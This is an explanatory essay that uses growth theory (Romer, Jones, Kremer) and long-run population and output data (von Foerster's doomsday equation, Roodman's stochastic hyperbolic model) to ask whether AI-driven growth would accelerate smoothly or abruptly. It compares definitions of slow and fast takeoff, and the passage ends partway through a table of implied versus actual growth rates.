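# Economic Growth Models and the Historical Record as Evidence on Whether AI Progress Would Be Smooth or Abrupt

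## What growth rates measure and what would count as a jump

Economic growth is the increase in what an economy produces. Economists have built models to explain it and have worked with historians to estimate output and population, roughly, going back many thousands of years. Some economists now use both the models and the estimates to ask what would happen to growth if artificial intelligence took over research. Research improves technology, and better technology lets people produce more. AI systems that did the research, including the research on better AI systems, could therefore speed up both technology and output. The statistician I. J. Good wrote of an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. People who take the possibility seriously disagree about its shape. Progress might speed up along a curve that an observer could roughly extrapolate, it might break away from what an observer would have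 expected from the earlier figures, or it might hardly speed up at all.

### Growth rates and doubling times

The world's economic output is usually measured by gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, adjusted for price changes. An article from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy explains that gross world product can double if people make twice as many things, or if they make the same number of things, each worth twice as much.

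A growth rate is the percentage by which this year's output exceeds last year's. The doubling time is how long output takes to double at that rate, and it is easier to compare across centuries. In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Davidson (2021) puts world growth since 1900 at about 3% a year, which doubles output every 20 to 30 years. He uses "explosive growth" to mean growth of 30% a year, at which output would double every two to three years.

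Growth is exponential when the growth rate, and therefore the doubling time, stays constant. Exponential growth can be slow, as in a savings account that earns a fixed 1% interest. Growth is superexponential when the percentage rate itself rises, so that each doubling tends to take less time than the one before. World output has grown this way over the very long run. The earliest doublings must have taken millennia, but *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) reports that output doubled between 2000 and 2019, to $74 trillion in 1990 dollars. Compared with that record, the roughly constant growth of the industrial era looks like "a recent historical anomaly" (Trammell and Korinek 2023, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*).

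Growth models calculate the growth rate using a production function, a formula for how much an economy can produce from given amounts of its inputs. The inputs are usually labour, capital (such as machines and buildings) and technology, meaning the knowledge of how to use the other two. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that a 1% change in another causes. If 1% more capital, with nothing else changed, yields 0.3% more output, the elasticity of output with respect to capital is 0.3. The elasticity of substitution instead measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is below one, the scarce input limits output no matter how much of the other there is.

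Trammell and Korinek use the opposite extreme, robots that replace workers perfectly, to show how an economy could become superexponential. With fixed technology, each robot can build the same number of new robots every year, so the number of robots grows exponentially. If the technology for building robots also improves, the growth rate itself rises. For example, the number of robots might double in the first year and triple in the second.

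### A formula for growth that feeds on itself

A simple way to write down accelerating growth is to tie the growth rate to the level of output. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, does it like this, with *y* for output:

$$\text{growth rate of } y = s\,y^{B}$$

The constant *s* sets the overall pace. *B* is an elasticity, meaning that when output is 1% higher, the growth rate is about *B* per cent higher (so 3% might become 3.02%, not 4%). If *B* is zero, growth doesn't depend on output and is exponential at the rate *s*. If *B* is above zero, growth is hyperbolic. Roodman's preferred estimate, from output figures that begin in 10,000 BCE, is 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, doubling output multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, so an economy growing at 3% would be growing at about 4.4% once its output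 had doubled.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes the same equation for the absolute increase per unit of time instead of the percentage increase. His exponent *r* therefore equals 1 + *B*, and the border between exponential and hyperbolic growth is at *r* = 1 instead of *B* = 0.

Solving the equation gives output at any time *t*, starting from a level *y*₀:

$$y(t) = \left(y_0^{-B} - sBt\right)^{-1/B}$$

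The quantity in brackets starts out positive and falls by the same amount every year. Output is that quantity raised to a negative power, so as the bracket closes in on zero, output heads for infinity. It gets there at

$$t_c = \frac{y_0^{-B}}{sB}$$

and this date is the finite-time singularity. The expression is less forbidding than it looks, because it equals one divided by the product of *B* and the starting growth rate. An economy that grows at 3% a year and obeys the formula with *B* = 1 has about 33 years left. With *B* = 0.55 it has about 61, and with *B* = 0.1 more than 300. Knowing that growth is hyperbolic tells you very little about when anything dramatic happens until you also know *B* and the current rate.

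Under the formula, each doubling takes 2^−*B* times as long as the last. With *B* = 1, each takes half as long, so successive doublings might take 8, 4, 2 and 1 years. Since 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + … adds up to 16, infinitely many doublings fit into 16 years. With *B* = 0.55, each takes about 68% as long as the last, so the doublings take 8, 5.5, 3.7, 2.5 and 1.7 years, and infinitely many fit into about 25 years.

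Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes the models hold all the way to the singularity, where output would become infinite. Researchers assume that some limit, negligible at first, comes to dominate before then, much as a population that starts out growing exponentially levels off when it runs short of space. A hyperbolic model that fails in its last few years could still have been accurate over an enormous range of output or capability, because so much of a hyperbola's rise comes in those years. Roodman gives one reason output would not become infinite. Calculus treats innovation as infinitely many steps, each infinitely small and instantly shared, but real inventions take time to spread. Calculating the same process in finite steps gives what he calls "really big numbers" rather than infinity.

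Superexponential growth doesn't have to be hyperbolic, either. In Ord's example, a quantity *A* increases at a rate equal to *A* times the logarithm of *A*. This growth is doubly exponential. Its percentage rate rises exponentially, so *A* overtakes every ordinary exponential, but it never reaches a singularity. Trammell and Korinek's robots would grow in this way if the technology for building them improved by a steady percentage each year.

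### Three things people mean by "abrupt"

If an invention raised world output by half in a single year and growth then returned to its earlier rate of 3% a year, the level of output would have jumped, but the growth rate would have changed only for that year.

Suppose instead that the growth rate jumps from 3% to 30% between one year and the next and stays there. The level of output doesn't jump on the day of the change, and a statistician could miss the change for the first few weeks. Ten years later, the economy is nearly 14 times its old size, compared with 1.3 times if growth had stayed at 3%.

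Or suppose the economy follows the hyperbola with *B* = 1. It goes from the start of an eight-year doubling to the start of a one-year doubling in 14 years, but it never leaves its earlier path, because one formula describes the whole of it. The acceleration is continuous but very fast. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, sketched a roughly similar future in his blog post *Hyperbolic growth*: a 20-year doubling of world output ending in 2025, then doublings of ten, five, two and one years, and a half-year doubling ending in June 2043. He wrote that he had little idea whether the acceleration would start in 2025, 2045 or 2075. People living through the early 2040s on that schedule would see output double three times in about three and a half years. That would feel like a rupture, even though each doubling on the schedule takes about half as long as the one before.

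The AI literature often combines these under the word "takeoff", the passage from AI with a small influence on the world to AI with an overwhelming one. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, treats speed and continuity as separate questions and allows all four combinations, but notes that writers often use "fast takeoff" and "discontinuous takeoff" interchangeably. It calls a change continuous if earlier trends would have let you see it coming. Christiano expects a gap of years between AI that is very powerful and AI that is incredibly powerful, but the LessWrong post *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* points out that the definition of continuity doesn't require a gap of any particular length.

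### Testing for a jump with doubling times

In 2018 Christiano proposed a test that uses only output figures. He suggested calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. He expected a slow takeoff because he thought weaker AI systems would transform the economy before the strongest ones arrived.

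Whether a hyperbola passes this test depends on *B*. Each doubling takes 2^−*B* times as long as the one before it, so the doubling just before the one-year doubling takes 2^*B* years. If *B* is at most 2, that is four years or less, so a four-year doubling has already happened and the curve counts as gradual. This threshold follows from Roodman's formula by arithmetic, but neither he nor Christiano states it.

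| *B* | Each doubling, relative to the last | Doubling just before the one-year doubling | Time between the end of the four-year doubling and the start of the one-year doubling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 68% | 1.5 years | 5.5 years | gradual |
| 1 | 50% | 2 years | 2 years | gradual |
| 2 | 25% | 4 years | none | gradual, just |
| 3 | 12.5% | 8 years | no four-year doubling in time | abrupt |

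Christiano's phrase "before the first 1 year interval" could mean before that year begins or before it ends. *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), from the AI forecasting research project AI Impacts, uses the first reading, in which a doubling in 4*n* years or less must finish before the *n*-year doubling starts. The table does the same. The second reading would make the test uninformative. A four-year window that ended just before the doubling year did would contain nearly all of that year's growth plus three earlier years of growth, so every hyperbola would pass.

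So a curve can reach infinity in finite time and still count as slow. Roodman's estimate of 0.55 is far below the threshold of 2, and even *B* = 1 is well under it. CeSIA's chapter, however, classifies hyperbolic growth as fast takeoff, so two people could agree on the entire curve and still disagree about whether to call it slow or fast.

The test also allows more abrupt breaks in growth than its wording suggests. Even when Christiano's rule is applied to intervals of every length, an economy whose growth rises in a single step passes as long as the new doubling time is at least a quarter of the old one. A sudden rise from 3% to 12% a year therefore passes, while one from 3% to 30% fails because the doubling time falls from 23 years to under three.

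Failing this test doesn't prove that anything in AI jumped. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a discussion on LessWrong, considers a world in which AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year in a smooth exponential, total output first doubles within one year as AI grows from 100% to 300% of human output. Over the four years before that, AI had grown from almost nothing to match human output, which, with a little human growth added, had already doubled the total. The economy therefore narrowly passes. If AI output grew appreciably faster than threefold a year, the economy would fail even though AI's growth was just as smooth, because that growth barely affects the total until AI is large.

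### Measuring a jump in years of earlier progress

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* uses a different measure for single technologies. It defines a discontinuity as a sudden departure from a previous trend, and measures its size as the number of years the gain would have taken at the old pace, minus the years it actually took. Suppose performance stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old pace but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of at least ten years substantial and one of at least a hundred years large. It calls a discontinuity "robust" only when a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it.

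This measure detects jumps in level well. The invention that raised output by half in one year produced as much growth as nearly 14 years at 3%, which is a discontinuity of about 13 years, yet it easily passes Christiano's test.

Jumps in growth rate are harder for AI Impacts' method to detect, because the result depends on how often the data were recorded. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate on explosive growth in the magazine Asterisk, the economist Matt Clancy gives the example of output per person growing at 2% a year and then at 20% for ten years. That decade would contain about 90 years of progress at the old rate. With one reading per decade, the method would record a discontinuity of roughly 80 years. With annual readings, the first year would contain nine years of progress, a discontinuity of eight years, which is below the ten-year threshold. The second year would look the same,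 and after two such points in a row AI Impacts' researchers generally start a new trend, so the method could miss a tenfold rise in the growth rate.

Measuring discontinuities in calendar years can make smooth acceleration look abrupt. AI Impacts' researchers normally treat a trend as linear or exponential and don't search for better-fitting curves, so hyperbolic growth repeatedly exceeds the trend they compare it with. If *B* = 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. With one reading per doubling and the pace of the previous doubling as the trend, a doubling that takes 500 years delivers 1,000 years of progress at the earlier pace and scores as a discontinuity of 500 years. A doubling that takes one year scores as a discontinuity of one year. The measure therefore finds large discontinuities early on, when growth is slow, and only small ones later, when it is fast, even though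 the proportional speed-up is the same throughout.

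## Theory: how growth models explain acceleration and steady growth without AI

Roodman's formula describes growth that feeds on itself, but a curve fitted to data can't explain why an economy would grow that way, or why the richest economies have grown at a nearly constant rate for more than a century. Growth theorists trace both patterns to the fact that any number of people can use the same idea at once.

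### Why ideas give increasing returns

Economists call a good rival if one person's use of it keeps others from using it. A machine is rival, and so is an hour of a doctor's time. Skills are rival too, since teaching a second person to add costs as much as teaching the first. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, built a theory of growth on the observation that designs and instructions are nonrival. Copying a design costs almost nothing compared with creating it. Charles Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, a review of Romer's Nobel-winning work, gives the example of oral rehydration therapy, a recipe of water, sugar, salts and minerals that saves children with diarrhoea and doesn't run out as more parents use it.

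To see what follows for production, write output as *F*(*A*, *X*), where *A* is the stock of ideas and *X* is everything rival: workers, buildings, materials. A firm that wants to double its output can build an identical factory across the street and staff it with identical workers. It doesn't have to invent the product again. Doubling the rival inputs alone therefore doubles output, and doubling the ideas as well more than doubles it:

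$$F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X), \qquad F(2A, 2X) > 2F(A, X)$$

Romer's example is a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte hard disk and makes 100,000 of them a year. With 20,000 hours, it could have designed a 30-megabyte disk that the same factory and workers could make. If it doubles the design hours, the factory and the workforce, it makes 200,000 30-megabyte disks a year, with three times the total storage. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

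Living standards depend on the total stock of ideas, not the number of ideas per person. As Jones puts it, one more computer makes one worker more productive, but the code for the first spreadsheet made any number of workers more productive. Doubling both people and machines leaves income per person unchanged if technology stays the same. But twice as many people can also include twice as many researchers, whose discoveries everyone can use.

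### From researchers to a growth rate

Romer assumed that each researcher's output of new ideas rises in proportion to the ideas already available. So the growth rate of technology depends only on how many trained people do research, and a fixed number of them can keep technology growing exponentially forever. He acknowledged that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result" of his model. He saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were shrinking, and he thought theory couldn't settle whether they would.

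Romer's equation has an awkward consequence, because more researchers should mean permanently faster growth. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrial countries contradicts this. They had put more and more people into research, and growth had not sped up. He proposed a modified version, the research equation:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

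The left-hand side is the technology that researchers add per unit of time, *L* is research labour and *δ* is a constant. The exponent λ is below one if researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's discoveries. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, which is easier to see after dividing both sides by *A*:

$$\text{growth rate of } A = \frac{\delta L^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

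With β = 0 and λ = 1, this is Romer's model. With β = 1, a researcher adds the same absolute amount whatever the state of technology, so a given team's percentage contribution shrinks as technology advances. Jones's 2019 review gives an estimate of about 3 for β in the economy as a whole. At that value, and with λ = 1, a 1% improvement requires eight times as many researchers once technology has doubled.

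If research labour stays fixed and β is above zero, *A* rises, the fraction falls, and growth fades without ever quite stopping. For growth to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow at the same rate. When research labour grows at rate *n*, the top grows at λ*n*. The bottom grows at β times the growth rate of *A*. Setting the two equal gives

$$\text{steady growth rate of } A = \frac{\lambda n}{\beta}$$

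With λ = 1 and β = 3, technology grows steadily by 1% a year if the number of researchers grows by 3% a year. Growth also converges to the steady rate, λ*n*/β, from either side. When technology grows faster than this, the fraction's denominator grows faster than its numerator, so growth slows. The reverse happens when technology grows more slowly. So the model can produce exponential growth without Romer's exact proportionality, as long as the number of researchers grows exponentially.

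### Ten times the researchers, once

Suppose that an economy is on this steady path, with technology growing by 1% a year, and that its research workforce suddenly becomes ten times as large. Afterwards the workforce goes on growing by 3% a year, as before. Solving the research equation gives these figures:

| Years after the increase | Growth rate of technology | Technology, relative to the old path |
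|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 7.9% | 1.08 |
| 5 | 4.4% | 1.31 |
| 10 | 3.0% | 1.49 |
| 20 | 2.0% | 1.72 |
| 50 | 1.3% | 2.00 |
| 100 | 1.05% | 2.12 |
| eventually | 1% | 2.15 |

The growth rate of technology rises tenfold on the first day, then falls, losing more than half of that increase within five years. The level of technology rises continuously, because even ten times as many researchers need time to add to the existing stock. It eventually settles at about 2.15 times its old path, because growth returns to normal only when *A*³ has risen tenfold relative to that path, and the cube root of 10 is about 2.15.

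That large gain equals about 77 years of progress at 1% a year, with 40 years' worth arriving in the first decade. Yet by AI Impacts' measure, the first annual reading would show a discontinuity of about eight years, too small to count as substantial. The outcome depends heavily on β. With β = 1, technology would end up ten times as high as on the old path, and with β = 0, growth would stay at ten times its old rate permanently.

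### Population and technology in a loop

In the research equation the number of researchers comes from outside the model. For most of history, though, the number of people depended on how much food they could produce, and so on technology. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, added this link. He wrote output as

$$Y = A\,p^{\alpha}$$

where *p* is population and the amount of land is fixed (and set to one). Because α is less than one, extra people working the same land add less and less. Income per person is therefore *A* times *p*^(α−1), which falls as population rises.

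Following Malthus, Kremer assumed that population grows when income per person is above some level *ȳ* and shrinks when it is below. In his simplest version population adjusts instantly, so income stays at *ȳ* and technology alone determines how many people there are:

$$p = \left(\frac{A}{\bar{y}}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

He used about a third as a generous estimate of 1 − α, the share of output due to land. At that value, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people at the same income per person. In *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, Ashraf and Galor (2011) treat as the central hypothesis of Malthusian theory that, before about 1800, better technology raised incomes only temporarily and eventually led to a larger population.

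Kremer's other assumption is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. The growth rate of technology is then *gp*, where *g* is research productivity per person. Since population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology,

$$\text{growth rate of } p = \frac{g}{1-\alpha}\,p$$

This is Roodman's formula with *B* = 1. Doubling the population doubles the growth rate, and since income per person doesn't change, total output follows the same hyperbola. No step in the derivation involves a jump. The model doesn't imply that populous countries outgrow small ones, because inventions spread. Kremer compares Belgium with Zaire. Belgium had fewer people but could draw on the inventions of at least as many people as Zaire could. He also checked the prediction against population estimates that go back a million years.

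When Kremer replaced his simple assumption about invention with Jones's research equation, the exponent changed. In the notation used here, it becomes

$$B = \lambda - (1-\alpha)\beta$$

A larger population comes with better technology, which makes the next improvement harder to find, so a high β weakens the loop. With λ = 1 and a land share of a third, β = 1 gives *B* = 2/3, which is still hyperbolic. But β = 3, the modern estimate, gives *B* = 0, and the loop would then have produced exponential growth with no acceleration.

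Whether that is a serious problem for the theory depends on how much land matters. Kremer also considered a version in which people accumulate capital and the land share is a tenth, and in that version β = 3 gives *B* = 0.7. So ideas can get steadily harder to find while growth accelerates, as Roodman also points out. Whether this happened in the past depends on how important land was, and the economies of the time left few records.

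Kremer considered whether technological growth could have accelerated by itself, without any effect from population. For this to reproduce the population record with a land share of a third, the growth rate of technology would have to rise with the cube of its level. Technology had roughly doubled since the Second World War, so its growth rate should have risen eightfold, but it did not rise by anything close to that.

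### How falling birth rates break the loop

Population growth levelled off in the second half of the twentieth century, which Kremer's simplest equation can't reproduce. His fuller model drops the assumption that population adjusts instantly. As technological progress speeds up, population has to grow faster and faster to absorb the gains. At first it nearly keeps pace, and income rises just enough to support the extra growth. But people can only have so many children, so once technology outpaces the maximum rate of population growth, income per person rises faster. Beyond a certain income, people have fewer children and population growth declines.

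In *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, Jones (1999) derived the fall in births from parents' choices. Raising children takes time that parents could spend earning. Near subsistence, a higher wage lets a family feed more children. At higher wages, the lost earnings matter more, so families choose to have fewer. Death rates fall throughout as consumption rises, so population growth first climbs and then drops, a pattern economists call the demographic transition. Technology growth in the model generally follows the same pattern, rising for a long time and then falling towards its steady rate.

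*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) describes the change from accelerating to steady growth as the breaking of a feedback loop. Until about 1880, more ideas led to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas. After that, richer people had fewer children, so extra output no longer produced extra researchers. Output still paid for more capital and better technology, but those two didn't have increasing returns unless labour grew too, so growth stopped accelerating. Davidson argues that growth could accelerate again because AI systems could play the role that population growth once did.

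With the loop broken, research labour grows at a rate *n* that no longer rises with output, and the research equation gives roughly exponential growth at λ*n*/β. With λ = 1 and β = 3, population growth of 1% a year would sustain technology growth of only a third of 1%. Rich countries did better partly because they kept moving a larger share of their people into research and educating them for longer. From these trends, Jones's *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (2002) concluded that the American economy was far from its steady state, even though its growth rate looked stable. The share of people in research can't rise forever, and in a later review Jones lists the end of such trends among the reasons growth could slow, along with slowing or negative population growth.

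Population doesn't fully explain the earlier acceleration either. In Jones's 1999 simulation, people produced about 110,000 times as many new ideas per year in the twentieth century as in 25,000 BCE. He attributes a factor of 108 to the larger population, a factor of 4 to the help that earlier discoveries gave to later ones, and a factor of 245 to institutions, such as property rights, that let inventors earn more from their work. Without the twentieth century's improvements in property rights, the simulated industrial revolution comes more than 300 years later. But Jones added changes in property rights to make the simulation match the population figures exactly. The factor of 245 therefore compensates for any errors elsewhere in the model, and is only as reliable as the rest of it.

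### Slow change that shows up suddenly

Kremer's model has a single way of producing goods, which improves at an increasing pace. Other economists explain the industrial revolution as a switch between two ways of producing. Roodman lists more than a dozen papers of this kind, including a 2002 paper by Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott. In a typical model, people divide a resource such as labour between two activities, say farming and manufacturing, and a slow trend such as rising productivity in manufacturing changes which activity is more profitable.

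A simplified case shows why such a switch can look abrupt. Suppose farming supports everyone at a constant wage, and manufacturing would at first pay only 5% of that wage. Manufacturing productivity improves by 1% a year. For 300 years nobody works in manufacturing, and the wage doesn't change. Then manufacturing catches up with farming, workers start to move into it, and from that year the wage rises by 1% a year.

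The wage doesn't jump, because the two activities pay the same at the moment of the switch, but its growth rate rises from zero to 1% in a single year. A historian with three centuries of wage records could not have predicted this change, but an engineer who had measured the productivity of the unused method could have predicted its date well in advance. Whether the transition counts as discontinuous in CeSIA's sense therefore depends on whether you have the wage records or the productivity measurements.

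*Population, Technology, and Growth* (Galor and Weil, 1998) explains the change through parents' decisions about children. In its model, the economy passes through three phases without any outside push. In the first, technology improves slowly, population growth absorbs the gains, and income per person stays flat. In the second, as the paper's later version describes it, technology and total output grow faster, and income per person begins to rise slowly, although population growth still absorbs much of the gain. In the third, parents start having fewer children and investing more in each, and population growth falls.

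Jones observes that in both Galor and Weil's model and Hansen and Prescott's, the forces at work from the start make something like an industrial revolution inevitable. In Robert Lucas's model, growth takes off only after an outside shock to the return on education and skills. Jones places his own model in between, because a revolution occurs for a range of plausible parameter values but its date is very sensitive to those values and to shocks. A model by Gary Becker, Kevin Murphy and Robert Tamura has two stable outcomes, one poor and one rich, and luck helps decide where an economy ends up. All of these models can produce a long period of flat income followed by fast growth, so the shape of the income curve alone isn't enough to determine whether the cause was a slow trend or a shock.

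### The knife-edge objection

Roodman argues that theory explains accelerating growth more easily than steady growth. If all the inputs in a standard growth model, including people, capital and technology, respond to output, the model almost never produces steady positive growth. Growth either speeds up without limit or dies away. It stays constant only if the exponents balance exactly or the modeller fixes the growth rate of some input outside the model.

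With a fixed number of researchers, Romer's model gives constant growth only if β is exactly zero. If technology starts out growing at 2% a year, a β of 0.1 halves the growth rate after 500 years, while a β of −0.1 makes technology infinite in the same time. Kremer's loop likewise gives constant growth only when λ equals (1 − α)β exactly. Economists call such a case a knife edge, because the slightest deviation eventually makes growth slow down or accelerate. This can take a very long time, however. In the Romer example, it would take 50 years if β were 1 or −1, but it takes 500 when β is only 0.1 away from zero, so a century or two of steady growth can't show that an economy is exactly on the knife edge.

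Jones responds in *Population and Ideas* (2003) by looking to population as the source of steady growth. The number of births depends on the number of parents, so if each couple has the same number of children in every generation, population grows exponentially without an exponent having to take a precise value. In the research equation, steady population growth then produces steady technological growth for any β above zero. This removes the knife-edge assumption that β is exactly zero, which nobody had a good reason to make. Steady growth depends instead on births being proportional to population, which is at least a natural assumption.

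Roodman calls the proposal sensible but finds that it fits the US record badly. US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. If λ and β stayed constant, a fourfold fall in *n* should have cut steady growth fourfold too, yet income per person has grown by a fairly even 1.7% a year since 1820.

Jones could answer in two ways. Ideas cross borders, so the relevant *n* is that of researchers worldwide, not of Americans. Rising research effort and education can also sustain growth for a while when population growth slows. Both answers are reasonable, but the second changes the explanation. If a rising research share happened to offset slowing population growth, then the steady growth of the past two centuries came from trends that balanced each other, and it could end when one of them does. Population growth isn't a biological constant in these models either. In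 his 1999 simulation, Jones assumes that it eventually falls to zero, so income per person keeps rising forever but at a rate that falls towards zero.

Even the population-based account depends on β staying roughly constant as technology advances, and Jones sees no obvious reason why it should. He compares research to a diamond mine, where rich veins alternate with poor ones and the diamonds eventually run out. Ideas might be easy to find for a while and then hard, or they might become easier to find until there are suddenly none left. Any such change in β would alter the growth rate of the economy even if the number of researchers kept growing at the same rate.

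## Long-run data: fitting one accelerating curve to population and output

If ideas had suddenly become much harder or easier to find, a curve with a single fixed *B* should fit the historical record badly. Researchers have fitted such curves since 1960, first to world population and later to world output. The curves follow thousands of years of estimates surprisingly closely, but stop fitting well in the second half of the twentieth century.

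### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted the best known of these curves. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his co-authors, who worked in electrical engineering, suggested that creatures who communicate can band together against nature, so that a larger human population would grow faster. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, left out any that looked like copies of others, and arrived at

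$$N = \frac{1.79\times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

where *N* is the number of people and *t* is the calendar year. The exponent corresponds to a *B* of about 1.01, almost exactly the value in Kremer's simplest model. The typical gap between the curve and an estimate was about 7%. The bracket reaches zero on 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years. The paper jokes that our descendants won't starve but will be "squeezed to death", and it proposes holding families to just over two children.

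It also calculates how accurately earlier rulers could have predicted the date from the population figures of their time. Charlemagne could have come within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. The errors shrink in years, but each is roughly an eighth to a quarter of the time that remained. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, prove a similar result for hyperbolic growth in which improvements arrive at random times. Uncertainty about the remaining time, as a share of that time, doesn't shrink as the singularity approaches.

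Li and colleagues wrote in October 2026, a month before von Foerster's date, and noted that world population was still finite. The formula gives about 1.7 trillion people for early that month. The real number is a little over eight billion. Roodman's population series, which ends in 2019, makes it possible to see when the two came apart:

| Year | Population, formula | Population, actual | Annual growth, formula | Annual growth, actual |
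|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.3 billion | 3.7 billion | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.7% | 1.6% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 6.9 billion | 5.9% | 1.2% |
| 2019 | 23 billion | 7.6 billion | 12.6% | 1.1% |

Population growth exceeded the formula's prediction for most of the 1960s and fell below it around 1974. By then population had built up a lead, so it didn't drop below the curve until about 1993. Willms's conference abstract, *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, even puts population ahead of the curve in 1994. Anyone who checked only population would have thought the formula still worked almost twenty years after growth fell below its prediction.

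The formula failed because people had fewer children. According to UN figures that Roodman cites, the average fell from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. The formula couldn't have held much longer anyway, because each doubling takes about half the time left before the date when it gives an infinite population. With twenty years left, the population would have had to double in ten. The margin of five and a half years measured only how precisely the 24 estimates fixed that date, not the chance that the population would stop following the curve.

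### Kremer's two tests

Kremer tested whether population grew faster in intervals between estimates when the interval began with more people. With this method, a plague that sets population back for centuries produces one outlier, whereas it would pull every later estimate off a curve fitted to dates. With data up to 1960, this regression gave a *B* of 1.22 with a standard error of 0.11. Another of his regressions gave 1.03, close to the 1 that his simplest model predicts.

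The regression can't show that larger populations caused the faster growth. Population, trade and the size of states all rose over the long run, and growth would correlate with any of them. So Kremer also compared regions that had lost contact with each other. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut off the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. People everywhere still lived by hunting and gathering, so the larger land masses presumably had more people.

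By about 1500, the five regions ranked in the same order by technology and population density as by size. The Old World came first, followed by the Americas, which had farming and cities. Mainland Australians still hunted and gathered, Tasmanians had fewer kinds of tools than the mainlanders, and the population of Flinders Island had died out.

This comparison tests whether more people produce more technology, and it doesn't rely on guesses about world population in 5000 BCE. But it covers only five places, and they differed in more than size. A bigger land mass also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate. Its shape may matter too. Roodman cites Jared Diamond's argument that Africa's north–south orientation created ecological barriers to the spread of inventions. I would also expect the same ranking whether larger populations sped up invention gradually or in steps, so the comparison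 supports Kremer's feedback loop but isn't evidence that the curve is smooth.

### Roodman's model of a random history

Roodman dated his paper June 2020 and posted it as a preprint in May 2026, but its figures still end in 2019. It covers total output instead of population, from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (four million people at $400 each) to $73.6 trillion in 2019, all in 1990 dollars. His model adds two terms to the hyperbolic formula:

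$$dY = \left(sY^{1+B} + \delta Y\right)dt + \sigma Y^{1+B/2}\,dW$$

The first term in the bracket is the familiar acceleration. The constant δ lets output decay slowly if people don't replace what they lose. In the last term, *dW* is one tiny step of a continuous random walk, and σ sets how large the shocks are. Because the shocks are random, the same four constants could have produced many different histories. Roodman imagines one run in which someone invents the wheel a thousand years early and another in which nobody ever does.

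Ordinary curve fitting treats each estimate's distance from the curve as a separate error. In Roodman's model, a shock instead changes the level from which all later growth starts, as a real plague or invention would. The model also handles uneven gaps between estimates, since his first two are 5,000 years apart and his recent ones ten. Kremer's regression applies the same equation to short and long gaps, but two five-year steps of that equation don't give the same result as one ten-year step. Roodman's equation applies at every instant, so he can calculate the range of outcomes for a gap of any length.

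To see how much this matters, Roodman simulated 10,000 histories with a true *B* of 0.552, then estimated *B* with his own method and with a regression like Kremer's. The estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05 with his method and 0.136 with the regression. The regression's estimates were too high by only 0.019 on average, which is too little to explain why Roodman gets a *B* of 0.56 when he fits his model to population, about half of Kremer's 1.03. Roodman's data extend through the fall in births, which probably explains some of the difference.

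For output, the result depends on where the series starts and on how often it samples the years since 1950:

| Output data | *B* (standard error) | Median explosion year (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| From 1,000,000 BCE, annual after 1950 | 0.52 (0.03) | 2060 (9 years) |
| From 1,000,000 BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.63 (0.04) | 2041 (7 years) |
| From 10,000 BCE, annual after 1950 | 0.43 (0.04) | 2073 (14 years) |
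| From 10,000 BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 (8 years) |

Roodman mildly prefers the last row. Annual figures include booms and recessions that soon reverse, which can make growth look less responsive to the level of output than it is. He leaves out the earliest estimates because language, which emerged 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, changed how people shared ideas. This is reasonable, but it means even the leading single-curve study allows for one break in human history.

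All four versions reject constant exponential growth. In the preferred one, the probability that output never explodes, starting from its 2019 level, is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. This figure assumes that the model is correct, and nobody can be nearly that sure of a four-constant model of the world economy. The median explosion year is also less stable than its standard error suggests. It was 2031 when Roodman stopped the same series in 2000, and adding the data through 2019 moved it to 2047.

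### Where the curve misses

The date moved because growth has not sped up as the formula requires. Putting Roodman's output figures into his preferred formula gives the growth rate it implies at the start of each period, which can be set against what happened:

| Period | Implied annual growth at the start | Actual average growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | 0.16% | 0.04% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
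| 1500–1820 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
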